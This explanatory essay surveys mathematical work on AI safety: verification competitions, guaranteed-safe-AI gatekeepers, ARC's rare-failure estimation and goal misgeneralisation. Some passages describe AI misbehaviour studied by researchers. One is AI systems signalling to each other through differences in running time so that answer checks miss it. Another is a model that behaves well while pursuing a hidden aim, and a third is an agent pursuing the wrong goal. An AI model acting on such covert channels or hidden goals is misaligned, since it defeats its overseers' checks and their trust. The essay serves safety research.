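# Mathematicians and AI safety: the open mathematical problems and the movement of academics into AI labs

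## Why might mathematicians have unusual influence on AI safety?

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. During 2026, several research mathematicians began to argue that their profession matters more to this work than its size would suggest. Some wanted colleagues to take up safety research, while others mainly wanted them to think before accepting a job at a frontier lab, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable AI models.

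The mathematician Xiaoyu He makes the argument most compactly in *Existential Risk from AI: An Exposition for Mathematicians*, an essay of August 2026. Alexander Gamburd (2026) quotes its central sentence in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, an essay on how machine-made proofs affect mathematics. Xiaoyu He gives three reasons why mathematicians have unusual leverage: AI research is speeding up partly because AI has become good at mathematics, universities are among the main suppliers of people to the labs, and "many unsolved problems in AI safety are substantively mathematical". The essay is structured like a mathematical paper, with numbered statements and a section of objections. It presents the profession's fear at the time, that AI may end mathematics as people know it, as only a corollary of a broader conjecture about the danger to humanity.

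The three premises are independent and support different kinds of influence. The second is about labour, because mathematicians can refuse to work for the labs. That would matter even if no safety problem involved mathematics. The academic who started a July 2026 forum thread, *mathematicians are feeling the doom*, had this kind of influence in mind. Persuading colleagues not to join the labs seemed much easier to this academic than turning them into safety researchers, which was "more of a stretch goal". The third premise is about the mathematical content of safety problems, and would hold even if no mathematician worked at a lab.

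The first premise gives the least reason for hope. Mathematics suits AI training because a computer can check the answers. A formal proof either passes the proof checker or fails, so labs don't have to pay human graders. In a follow-up essay, published under the name alkjash, Xiaoyu He adds that mathematicians helped build FrontierMath and First Proof, two test sets that labs use to judge their models, and that these tests are probably part of the reason current models are so strong in mathematics. So mathematicians have already steered AI toward greater ability. It is a further claim that mathematical ability speeds up AI research in general. OpenAI reported about three AI workdays of effort for each human workday in its research organisation in August 2026, but that figure alone doesn't show how much of the effort depended on mathematical skill.

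Ben Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, gives a reason for influence that is not among Xiaoyu He's three, which is that mathematicians are credible witnesses. People often dismiss warnings about AI as hype from the companies that sell it. Green argues that mathematicians, perhaps more than other scientists, can judge the pace of development because they have watched it in their own subject. On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, made this argument in a letter to its president. The argument seems right about speed, but it carries less weight on whether people will be able to control the resulting systems, since how quickly AI proves theorems is no direct evidence either way.

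### Networks, weights and training

To judge the third premise one needs to know what kind of object an AI system is. Nearly all current systems are neural networks. A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, up to trillions in the largest. These numbers are its weights. Engineers compose the function from simple layers, each of which takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a matrix *W*, adds a list *b*, and applies a fixed function σ to every entry of the result:

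*x* ↦ σ(*Wx* + *b*)

A common choice of σ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The entries of *W* and *b* are called weights. The values the layers output for a particular input are called activations. Activations change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

Training is the search for good weights. It needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data and that training tries to make small. The smallest possible case shows the method. Take a network with a single weight *w* that multiplies its input by *w*, and a single training example: on input 2, the output should be 6. With squared error as the loss,

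*L*(*w*) = (2*w* − 6)²

At *w* = 1, the loss is 16 and its derivative is −16, so raising *w* slightly will lower the loss. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, moves the weight a small step against the derivative: *w* ← *w* − η*L*′(*w*). With a step size η of 0.05, the weight becomes 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring *w* towards 3, where the loss is zero. The same rule applies to a large network with billions of weights, using the gradient (the list of derivatives with respect to all the weights) instead of a single derivative.

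A language model, the kind of network behind chat systems, is first trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token is "Paris", the loss is about 0.1 if the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. Companies then train the model further to follow instructions and to do well at tasks such as mathematics and programming.

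Nobody in this procedure specifies what the network should do on inputs outside the training data. If the toy network has a second weight and computes *w*₁*x* + *w*₂, the weights (3, 0) and (0, 6) both fit the same single example perfectly. On input 10, however, the first pair gives 30 and the second gives 6. The loss is zero for both pairs, so it provides no basis for choosing between them. Generalisation is how a trained network behaves on inputs outside its training data, and much of the worry about AI concerns generalisation in systems whose mistakes would be serious.

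Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. Capabilities research makes systems more able, as distinct from safer. The two overlap in practice. For example, alkjash mentions a proposal in which a model thinks slowly to produce answers better than its first reactions, then trains on those answers until the better judgement becomes automatic. Researchers developed this method at the border of the two fields, and it is useful both to people who want safe models and to people who want powerful ones. Mathematicians who prove theorems about training likewise can't control who applies them.

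### When is a safety problem a mathematical one?

"Substantively mathematical" is a more useful label if it only covers problems that meet three conditions. People can define the problem's terms precisely, they can check a proposed solution by proof or calculation, and they need a new theorem or definition to solve it, rather than more data or a political decision. Without these conditions, the label could cover every question about neural networks, even whether a company should release one, because every neural network is made of matrices.

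*Math for AI Safety* (2026), a survey by the mathematician Lionel Levine, supplies problems that meet these conditions. It invites mathematicians with no experience of AI safety into the field, and Levine keeps a growing collection of open problems in a public repository called MAIS. One of them starts from an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to move right, so when the coin was somewhere else, it used its skill to pursue the wrong goal.

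Levine simplifies the game to one dimension. A small two-layer network starts from random weights and learns by gradient descent to imitate perfect play. In a fraction ε of the training rounds, the coin is in a random place. The problem is to find a formula for the probability that the trained network follows "move right" in a test position where the two rules give different moves, in terms of ε, the network's width and how the input encodes the position.

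Every term in this problem has a definition, and a referee could check a proof. More data would help only a little. Anyone can run the experiment on a laptop for a given width and ε, but many such runs would not by themselves give a formula. For linear rules, a theorem shows that the encoding of the input determines the outcome, whatever the starting weights. For networks of finite width the problem is open, even at width two with no randomised rounds. The remaining doubt is whether a formula for a one-dimensional coin game would carry over to a language model, but the problem would meet all three conditions even if it did not.

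### From defining a goal to deploying a system

Whole AI systems are messier than single problems, and mathematics is involved in only some parts of building them. Levine divides the process into five stages: defining the desired behaviour, measuring it, training the system, testing it, and deploying it. He illustrates these stages with a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities.

The tool is defined as one that takes some hypotheses and a proposed inequality, and either produces a formal proof that a computer can check or answers "unknown". Its makers measure success by the fraction of benchmark statements it proves within limits on time and length. They train it on many existing proofs, test it on inequalities they held back, and then let mathematicians ask it for the small results they need in their own work.

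Each user complaint then points to a fault in an earlier stage of the tool's development. Suppose a user wants a proof that *x* + 1/*x* ≥ 2 for every positive *x*. The tool might return a correct proof of a weaker statement, *x* + 1/*x* ≥ 1, because the definition failed to tie the formal statement to the intended one. The measure is at fault if the tool has a high pass rate because the benchmark is full of short, formulaic exercises, but the user needs one difficult lemma. The tool may also fail at boundary cases, such as *x* = 1, where the two sides are equal, or *x* = 0, where the expression is undefined, because such cases were rare in the training proofs. And it may have passed its test only because the held-back examples reused the same standard forms and substitutions as the training examples. Levine matches each repair to a piece of mathematics. Formal specification would repair the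 definition, scoring rules the measure, the design of distributions the training set, and the deliberate construction of hard cases the test.

The example is instructive partly because it is so favourable. Mathematicians already agree on what a proof is, a program can check whether something is a proof, and nobody has to decide what the tool is for.

Levine's second example uses the same five stages. A company builds a system that recommends content and is supposed to benefit its users. The company leaves "benefit" undefined and measures success by the time users spend on the platform. Content that leaves people angry, anxious, misinformed or addicted can then score well because it holds their attention. In a toy version, the system chooses between an item that holds a user for 10 minutes and does 3 units of good, and one that holds the user for 25 minutes and does 2 units of harm, and it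 picks the second. The arithmetic is trivial, but the numbers for good and harm don't come from a theorem, because assigning them means deciding what is good for people, whose opinion counts and who may overrule it. Levine says that what AI in general ought to do, and who decides, are questions of philosophy, ethics, economics and politics.

So "make the recommender beneficial" fails the test, although parts of it pass. Once someone has defined benefit, how far a system that maximises time on the platform may stray from it is a legitimate mathematical question. Safety researchers make a similar distinction between outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing which preferences an AI should have. Inner alignment is the problem of getting those preferences into the system robustly, when training selects for good outward behaviour and does not necessarily produce matching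 internals. alkjash calls the inner problem technical and the outer one more a matter of moral philosophy. If that is right, the third premise covers at most half of alignment, and a mathematician who solves that half will have found a reliable way to give an AI whatever values someone else chooses.

A class of problems that nobody can yet state falls between the two examples. Many of these problems are in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of goals, beliefs and reasoning in artificial agents. For example, a reasoner may want to ask what would follow if a program that in fact outputs 1 were to output 2 instead. No consistent world exists in which it does, so the ordinary rules of probability can't answer the question. One commenter in *mathematicians are feeling the doom* used this case to argue that many safety problems are either ill-defined or too hard, and that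 even listing the properties a solution should have would take philosophical progress. Another, looking back on years in the field, said that alignment seems like a programming problem, then like a mathematics problem, and turns out to be a philosophical and conceptual one.

The objection is serious, but weaker than it seems. Mathematicians have often had to find the definition before they could find the theorem. Finding a definition of this sort takes insight, whereas defining "benefit" requires a choice among values. The harder part of the first commenter's point is that a formal version has to be simple enough to work on while keeping some connection with real AI systems, and it is easy to lose that connection by simplifying. How much of AI safety is substantively mathematical depends largely on how often a formal version can do both.

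### Properties to aim for, and people to work on them

Levine answers this worry by choosing his targets carefully. He proposes that a safe AI system would be legible, steerable and cooperative. It is legible to the extent that researchers can understand how it represents concepts internally. It is steerable to the extent that developers and users can change its behaviour predictably by applying simple interventions while it runs. It is cooperative if its interactions with people and other AI systems lead to outcomes that are broadly good for humanity. A single system cannot be cooperative in isolation, because cooperativeness is a property of a whole society of humans and machines.

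Levine chose dry terms on purpose. He thinks defining and measuring them seems feasible, though only with great mathematical effort, and that engineers could then train and test for them. He also reports that many safety researchers think the list lacks something essential, which they describe with words like "love" and "soul". The list also leaves "good" undefined in "broadly good outcomes for humanity", just as "benefit" was undefined for the recommender that was supposed to benefit its users. Game theory can establish when agents with given pay-offs will cooperate, but someone has to choose those pay-offs. Legibility and steerability look easier to define mathematically, but they are further from what people ultimately want, since a perfectly steerable system does whatever the person steering it wants, even if that is harmful.

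Levine distinguishes three stances that a mathematician can take towards AI, and one person can hold several at once. The artisanal mathematician makes mathematics by and for humans, and values a proof for its beauty and the understanding it gives. Until very recently, this described nearly all mathematicians. The industrial mathematician works with AI as a collaborator, often to produce machine-checked proofs. The civic mathematician asks which theorems would do the most good for people outside mathematics, and Levine wants colleagues to try this stance. His own survey has a civic aim, but he used the industrial approach by writing it with AI systems.

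The argument for influence rests on the unstated assumption that enough mathematicians will make that move. Xiaoyu He is not optimistic that they will. Gamburd quotes a remark that mathematicians tend to cope with heavy things by turning to enticing little puzzles. A repository of open problems could put this habit to good use, or it might just give mathematicians more respectable puzzles to distract themselves with.

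In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Timothy Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematicians have the right sort of training to contribute. He joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, founded by Jacob Tsimerman, who gave up mathematical research for the subject immediately after winning a Fields Medal. But Gowers reports that Tsimerman expects something like an international treaty to slow AI development would do far more for safety than better theory, especially in the short term. A treaty fails the last condition of the test above, because the obstacle is getting governments to agree. The case for mathematics is therefore that it could add to other efforts. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight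 million.

The calculation correctly takes a thousandth of a world population of more than eight billion, but the 0.1 is an illustration that nobody has derived from anything. The calculation also counts only work that helps. In the wartime precedent that alkjash offers, mathematicians contributed to cryptography, ballistics, operations research and game theory, but also to the atomic bomb. A commenter in *mathematicians are feeling the doom* thought that mathematics had so far mostly made matters worse, by making AI systems more capable with little regard for whether anyone could control them. If that is true, mathematicians' influence could be as large as the calculation suggests but harmful.

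Of Xiaoyu He's three premises, the third is the one mathematicians can best examine with their own tools. It involves several technical questions. Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe? Can a theory predict what a network will learn, and can researchers recover the concepts inside it afterwards? What is an agent, and when can agents trust each other? Can a weaker judge check a stronger machine? There is also a record of earlier attempts by safety researchers to recruit mathematicians. The first premise creates a difficulty, because if AI can now prove theorems that defeated the experts, it is unclear what safety work is left for mathematicians. Assessing the second requires figures on how many academics move to AI labs and by what routes, and a judgement on whether safety work goes better inside a lab or outside it. Even if all three premises hold, it is still an open question whether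 mathematicians can act together as a profession, and whether governments and companies would listen.

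## Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

Nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe. Researchers can already prove things about neural networks, but only narrow facts about small networks. One obstacle is that the computation needed for a proof grows quickly with the size of the network. The other is that nobody has defined "safe" for a general-purpose AI system precisely enough to start a proof.

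Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification on every allowed input. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The proof requires a complete description of the system, a specification, and a set of allowed inputs. For a trained network, the description is the easy part, because its layers and weights define it completely.

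### A proof about a two-neuron network

Consider the network

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

where ReLU is the usual name for the function σ that replaces negative numbers with zero. The allowed inputs are the numbers between −1 and 1, and the specification is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Someone who tests a million values of *x* will find no violation, but infinitely many values will remain untested.

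Interval arithmetic deals with all of them at once. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, so does −*x*, so each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1 and *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification. The true maximum is 1, because *y* is the absolute value of *x*. The calculation allows both terms to equal 1 together, which would require *x* to be both 1 and −1.

Splitting the inputs at 0 fixes this. When *x* is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−*x*) is exactly 0, so *y* is at most 1. When *x* is between −1 and 0, ReLU(*x*) is exactly 0, and *y* is again at most 1. The two cases cover every allowed input, so the specification holds. This method, called branch-and-bound, calculates a bound and, wherever it is too loose, splits the problem and bounds each part separately. It stops when every part has a good enough bound or when it finds a counterexample, which is an input that breaks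 the specification.

Better bounds mean fewer splits. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. Using that line for both terms gives

*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (−*x* + 1)/2 = 1

The *x* terms cancel, and the exact bound appears without any splitting. The best current verifiers combine straight-line bounds like this one with branch-and-bound.

Verification takes so much computation because of splitting. A verifier may have to split on every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, and *k* such neurons give up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> cases, or about 10<sup>90</sup> for 300 neurons. In practice, verifiers avoid checking nearly all of these cases individually because a good bound often settles a whole group at once. But a bigger network usually has more such neurons, and looser bounds in its later layers.

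### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The field holds a yearly competition in which each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool scores by proving that the network meets the specification or by finding a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,618 tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second. The field is growing. Eight teams took part the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

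| Task | Weights in the network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Classifying images among 200 categories | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Classifying images with VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

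VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition. A frontier model with a trillion weights is about 7,000 times larger. The competition's transformers may be a fairer comparison, since language models use the same general design, and the frontier model is about 13 million times larger than those. These transformers had two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification feasible. The tools also had to determine only whether changing each colour value of a small picture by at most one brightness level could alter the classification. The winning tool did this for about three in five pictures.

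Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, though it finished only tenth overall. That result deserves some caution because the designers had removed most of the pictures with counterexamples beforehand, so a faulty tool could report proofs for every task with little risk of being caught. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned logic puzzles known as 3-SAT problems into networks. Each puzzle has a list of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause names three conditions, at least one of which must hold, and the solver must decide whether any assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. A puzzle with 100 variables and 500 clauses becomes a network with only 700 hidden neurons. No known method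 solves all 3-SAT problems in a time that grows only polynomially with their size, so a verifier that was fast on every network would be a major discovery in computer science. Yet four tools solved all 100 of Manino's puzzles. The difficulty of the worst cases does not rule out a method that is fast on trained networks, which may not be worst cases.

Verifiers can also have bugs. In the main track, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer and another tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94. Most verification algorithms also assume exact real numbers, but computers round, so a network may behave differently from its mathematical description when an output is very close to a limit. The competition does not yet require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, like those mathematicians can write in the proof language Lean. Ladner and colleagues list this as a longer-term goal.

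The sentence task in the table comes closest to the worries people have about chatbots. Its networks help decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers rewrote each sentence in many ways that kept its meaning, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked whether the small network classifies the whole box correctly. The verifier settled every case, showing that the network classifies 418 boxes correctly throughout and fails somewhere in the other 662. However, the proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers. They also don't cover every sentence with the same meaning, because a paraphrase nobody thought of may fall outside the box.

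### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and co-authors, proposes a more ambitious use of proof. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

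A heating controller is a small example. Let *d* be a room's temperature minus its target temperature, in degrees. The world model is that every minute the controller halves *d* and the weather adds a disturbance *w* of at most one degree in either direction, so *d* becomes *d*/2 + *w*. The specification is that *d* stays between −2 and 2. If *d* is within those limits now, *d*/2 is between −1 and 1, so *d*/2 + *w* is between −2 and 2. By induction, a room that starts within the limits stays within them.

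In this example, the certificate is the range from −2 to 2. Finding such a range can be hard in a complicated system, but checking it is much easier and doesn't depend on trusting whoever found it. An untrustworthy AI could therefore design the controller and search for the certificate, while a small trusted program, called a gatekeeper, rejects any design whose certificate fails the check. This method doesn't require anyone to verify the AI's own billions of weights.

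The main objection is that most harm can't be measured the way temperature can. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, records a consensus that the same action can be a nuisance in one setting and a catastrophe in another. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs care. The participants also thought formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody has a formula for them.

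Supporters reply that a specification need not define harm in general. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann proposes limits on the probability of a particular harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. An electricity grid operator could set such a limit for blackouts. Where people disagree about acceptable risk, Ammann wants methods for finding out what they prefer and for bargaining between them. This answer seems good for grids but weak for a general assistant, because nobody can list in advance all the harms it might cause.

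A world model can also be wrong in ways its makers don't suspect. Suppose someone opens a window in winter and the disturbance reaches 1.5 degrees. A room already 2 degrees off target is then 2.5 degrees off. The proof is still valid, but it only covers a room with the window shut. The usual responses are to use ranges in the model where probabilities are unknown, and to monitor the system while it runs. If the room was exactly on target when the window opened, *d* goes from 0 to 1.5. A monitor can detect that the disturbance was larger than the model allows and switch to a backup controller before the temperature crosses the limit. In the room that was already 2 degrees off, the warning comes too late. A temperature monitor also can't detect carbon monoxide leaking from the boiler, because the model has no variable for it.

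Proofs also leave out whatever the verifier doesn't check. In *contributing to an open problems list*, a mailing-list discussion that Kumar (2025) began, the researcher Quinn Dougherty gave the example of hidden messages in code. Two programs can return the same answer on every input but take different numbers of steps. One AI system could use this difference to signal to another, even though both programs pass a check of their answers. Dougherty had a partial definition of code that can't carry such messages, but was unsure how far it could be developed.

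Ammann accepts that proofs shift trust to specifications and assumptions, and wants better tools for inspecting them. The shift is an improvement if the assumptions are few enough to read. Little evidence exists on whether whole gatekeeper systems work. In 2025 Dougherty was still arguing that someone should build them for toy problems and try to break them.

### The British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing these ideas since mid-2024 in a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first and Ammann now directs. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

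In November 2025, ARIA moved £18 million from building specialised AI models for the programme to work on the mathematical tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved so quickly that building specialised ones no longer made sense. By May 2026, Ammann had also concluded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

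That choice has a good precedent. In an earlier American military programme, software components with formal proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter with a crew. Such proofs took so much human effort that few people wrote them for large systems, and AI could remove that obstacle. But the newer programme has largely moved from proving that AI is safe to using AI to prove that other things are safe, above all software. Better software security would limit the damage a misbehaving AI could do, but it would not prove that any AI is safe.

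Mathematicians still play a large part in the programme. In one group of projects, researchers are looking for a common language for combining very different kinds of models, such as differential equations, random processes and computer programs. Ammann is betting that category theory will supply it. By May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for the tools part of the programme but still had some for applications. It reviews new proposals every quarter but expects to fund few of them, and the programme ends in late 2027.

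ARIA also makes smaller grants for riskier mathematics. Its *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 grants of up to £500,000 each, or at most £7.5 million in total. Manino and Mirco Giacobbe have one for verifying AI safety at the hardware level. Others went to Vanessa Kosoy for a theory of alignment based on learning theory, to Daniel Murfet for work on singular learning theory, and to Ciaran McCreesh for software that solves constraint problems and proves its answers correct. Several of these projects don't attempt proofs about AI systems. ARIA seems to be funding a range of mathematics because nobody knows which part will matter.

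### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center has given up on strict proof and is looking for a substitute. Its researchers have described their work as an attempt to combine formal verification with interpretability, the reverse-engineering of a network into parts that people can understand.

ARC wants to calculate the rate of rare failures from an AI system's weights, without having to observe a failure first. Suppose a program can recognise catastrophic actions, and the budget allows 10,000 test runs of the system. If the system fails on one input in a million, the chance of seeing even one failure is about 1%, so the test results will almost certainly look the same as those of a system that never fails. A company with a billion users would then discover the failures after release.

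The calculation relies on the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. If a failure requires two conditions inside the network, each with a probability of one in a thousand, the estimate is one in a million. If both conditions turn out to have the same cause, the true rate could be one in a thousand, and the estimate has to be corrected, whereas a proof would never need correcting. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022) proposed this approach, and Mark Xu, who co-wrote the paper, discussed it on the podcast AXRP in 2023.

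A heuristic estimator is a procedure that makes such estimates systematically. It takes a description of a calculation and any known arguments about its structure, and returns a best guess that can be revised in light of new arguments. For example, suppose the input *x* to the two-neuron network from earlier is drawn from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, and we want to estimate the variance of *y*. Each ReLU term has a variance of about 0.34, so if we presume the terms are independent, the variance of their sum is about 0.68. But the two neurons are never active together, because *x* can't be positive and negative at once. The terms therefore have a covariance of about −0.16, which counts twice in the variance of the sum, so the estimate falls to the exact answer, about 0.36.

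The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, explains this with prime factors. A number gets the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The problem is to estimate the average value for the numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion.

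Among the numbers from 1 to 8, three have the value +1 and five have −1, a total of −2. Treating these eight as a sample gives an estimated average of −2/8, or −0.25. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that the values behave like independent coin flips, so the average should be about 0. The eight known values then change only their own share of the total, so the new estimate is −2/2<sup>30</sup>, about −0.000000002. The second estimate is far better, since the true average is very close to zero.

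The quality of that answer depends on the presumption of independence. Mathematicians can prove part of it, that +1 and −1 are about equally common in the long run. The Riemann hypothesis implies the stronger result that the total up to *N* grows hardly faster than the square root of *N*, as it would for coin flips. This falls short of full independence, but it is enough to keep the average tiny. The estimator presumes full independence without proof, as it would have to for a neural network.

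### Does every strange coincidence have an explanation?

An estimator that presumes independence will fail whenever a network contains structure that the estimator doesn't know about. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore needs that structure to be discoverable. Timothy Gowers had suggested a similar principle for mathematics, that an outrageous coincidence should have a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about circuits.

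The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which take a string of 3*n* bits and return another of the same length, with a different output for every input. A circuit has the special property if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. For *n* = 5, there are 1,024 inputs that end in five zeros. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each output would have a 1 in 32 chance of ending the same way, and there would be 32 matches on average. The probability of no match is around one in 10<sup>14</sup>, so a circuit with the property is very unlikely to have it by luck.

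According to the conjecture, there is a fast algorithm that takes a circuit and a short string of advice and either accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the algorithm accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. If the conjecture is true, every coincidence of this kind has a short explanation that a computer can check quickly.

The conjecture is believable because the 99% allows the algorithm some mistakes. If the algorithm could never accept a circuit without the property, its advice would amount to a short proof that a huge search has no solution, and most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist. ARC asks for something weaker than proof that might still be useful. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under plausible extra assumptions, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

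Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, has said that ARC would drop the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits turned out to have the property, because it would then no longer be an outrageous coincidence. The conjecture was still open in early December 2026. It easily passes the test for a mathematical problem, since every term is defined and only a proof or a refutation will settle it. Its connection with safety is looser, because even if the conjecture is true, people may be unable to find the advice it says exists, and a neural network is not a reversible circuit.

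### Beating random sampling

ARC's working goal since about 2025 has been the matching sampling principle, which is that for any network design, there should be a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as random sampling on typical networks of that design. This standard is practical because anyone can run both methods with the same amount of computing and compare the errors.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports the main success so far. The task is to estimate the average output of a ReLU network with random weights when its inputs are drawn from a bell curve. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs for an error of about ε, and each run of a network with *n* neurons per layer takes roughly *n*² operations per layer, so the total time grows as *n*²/ε². For suitably small errors and a fixed number of layers, the time ARC's best algorithm takes grows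 as *n*/ε², so it is faster than sampling once the network is wide enough.

The algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution for each layer's activations in turn, without running the network. It describes these distributions with cumulants, a series of numbers that begins with the mean and the variance. For an exact bell curve, all the later cumulants are zero. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many weakly related terms, so its distribution is close to a bell curve, and a few later cumulants are enough to correct the difference.

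On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's best algorithms beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation. In some cases they matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The results for rare events matter more for safety. With about the computation needed for *N* samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* with an error below 30%. For 10,000 samples, that would be a one-in-a-million event, which sampling would almost always miss.

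These gains are real, but the problem is artificial because random networks do nothing useful. Training creates structure that the method ignores, and it can make particular deviations from the bell curve important. The algorithms also get worse faster than sampling does as layers are added, and they often take longer on actual hardware because ARC hasn't tried to make them fast.

ARC has also run experiments on small but real language models. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton, describes experiments in which methods that look at the weights and activations estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling. According to *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, these methods did not beat red-teaming, a direct search for inputs that trigger the rare behaviour. ARC argues against relying on red-teaming because some failures may have triggers that no feasible search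 can find.

The plan for trained networks is to record each new piece of structure as it appears during training and pass it to the estimator as advice. Looking for that structure only after training might be hopeless. Most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled in the same way, only a record of how they arose would help.

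In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher questions whether the advice would cover the right things. If an AI behaves well for now while pursuing a hidden aim, that aim may contribute nothing to its good performance. An explanation of why the network performs well could then leave the aim out, and an explanation of everything in the network would be impossibly long. Someone at ARC replied in 2026 that ARC's answers were now much clearer, though perhaps no more comforting.

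The objections to guaranteed safe AI also apply to ARC's approach. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, it needs a definition of catastrophe and a description of the inputs the system will receive. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls the question of what to align an AI to the most neglected part of the agenda. The term "mechanistic" also has no agreed definition yet.

The sampling problems appeal to mathematicians outside the Alignment Research Center (ARC) because people can work on them separately. One person can work on transformers while another works on a model from physics, and each can tell whether a new estimator beats sampling. ARC has opened a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. The work on trained networks is much less ready for outsiders. ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and the same author writes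 that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

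## Can a theory predict what a neural network will learn?

Theory can predict what a few very simple networks will learn. For the networks inside chatbots, researchers can measure some of what changes during training, but nobody can reliably say in advance how a model will behave in situations its training didn't cover. Learning theory studies which network training will produce, whereas formal verification and ARC's estimates both start from a finished network.

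The toy network with two weights showed that the training data do not determine what a network will learn. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats this as a safety problem because a model can achieve a low training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting. A perfect score on the training data is also weak evidence that a large network has learned anything, because large networks can fit random labels, a 2017 result by Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors that Levine cites. They proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels on *n* points in *d* dimensions. For 1,000 images of 100 pixels each, that is only 2,100 weights.

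### A skilled agent with the wrong goal

The coin-collecting agent described earlier, which learned to move right, comes from a 2022 paper by Lauro Langosco and co-authors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to illustrate goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. If the agent's skills had failed to generalise, it would have wandered around and achieved little.

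Langosco and co-authors also offered a partly formal definition of misgeneralisation, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises. An agent misgeneralises if assuming it has a goal explains its behaviour better than assuming it has none, and if the agent earns little reward by the designers' true standard. They defined the first condition mathematically but didn't specify how little reward meets the second.

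A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) concerns two goals that call for the same best actions in every training situation but conflict badly in some other situation. A training process that guarantees only a capable agent with the best possible behaviour in training may produce one that pursues the wrong goal. An agent that is good at the wrong goal everywhere also takes the best actions for the right goal in training, so nothing in training rules it out. The lemma doesn't establish how often this will happen, which depends on which solutions training tends to find among the many that fit the data.

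### Counting near-optimal weights

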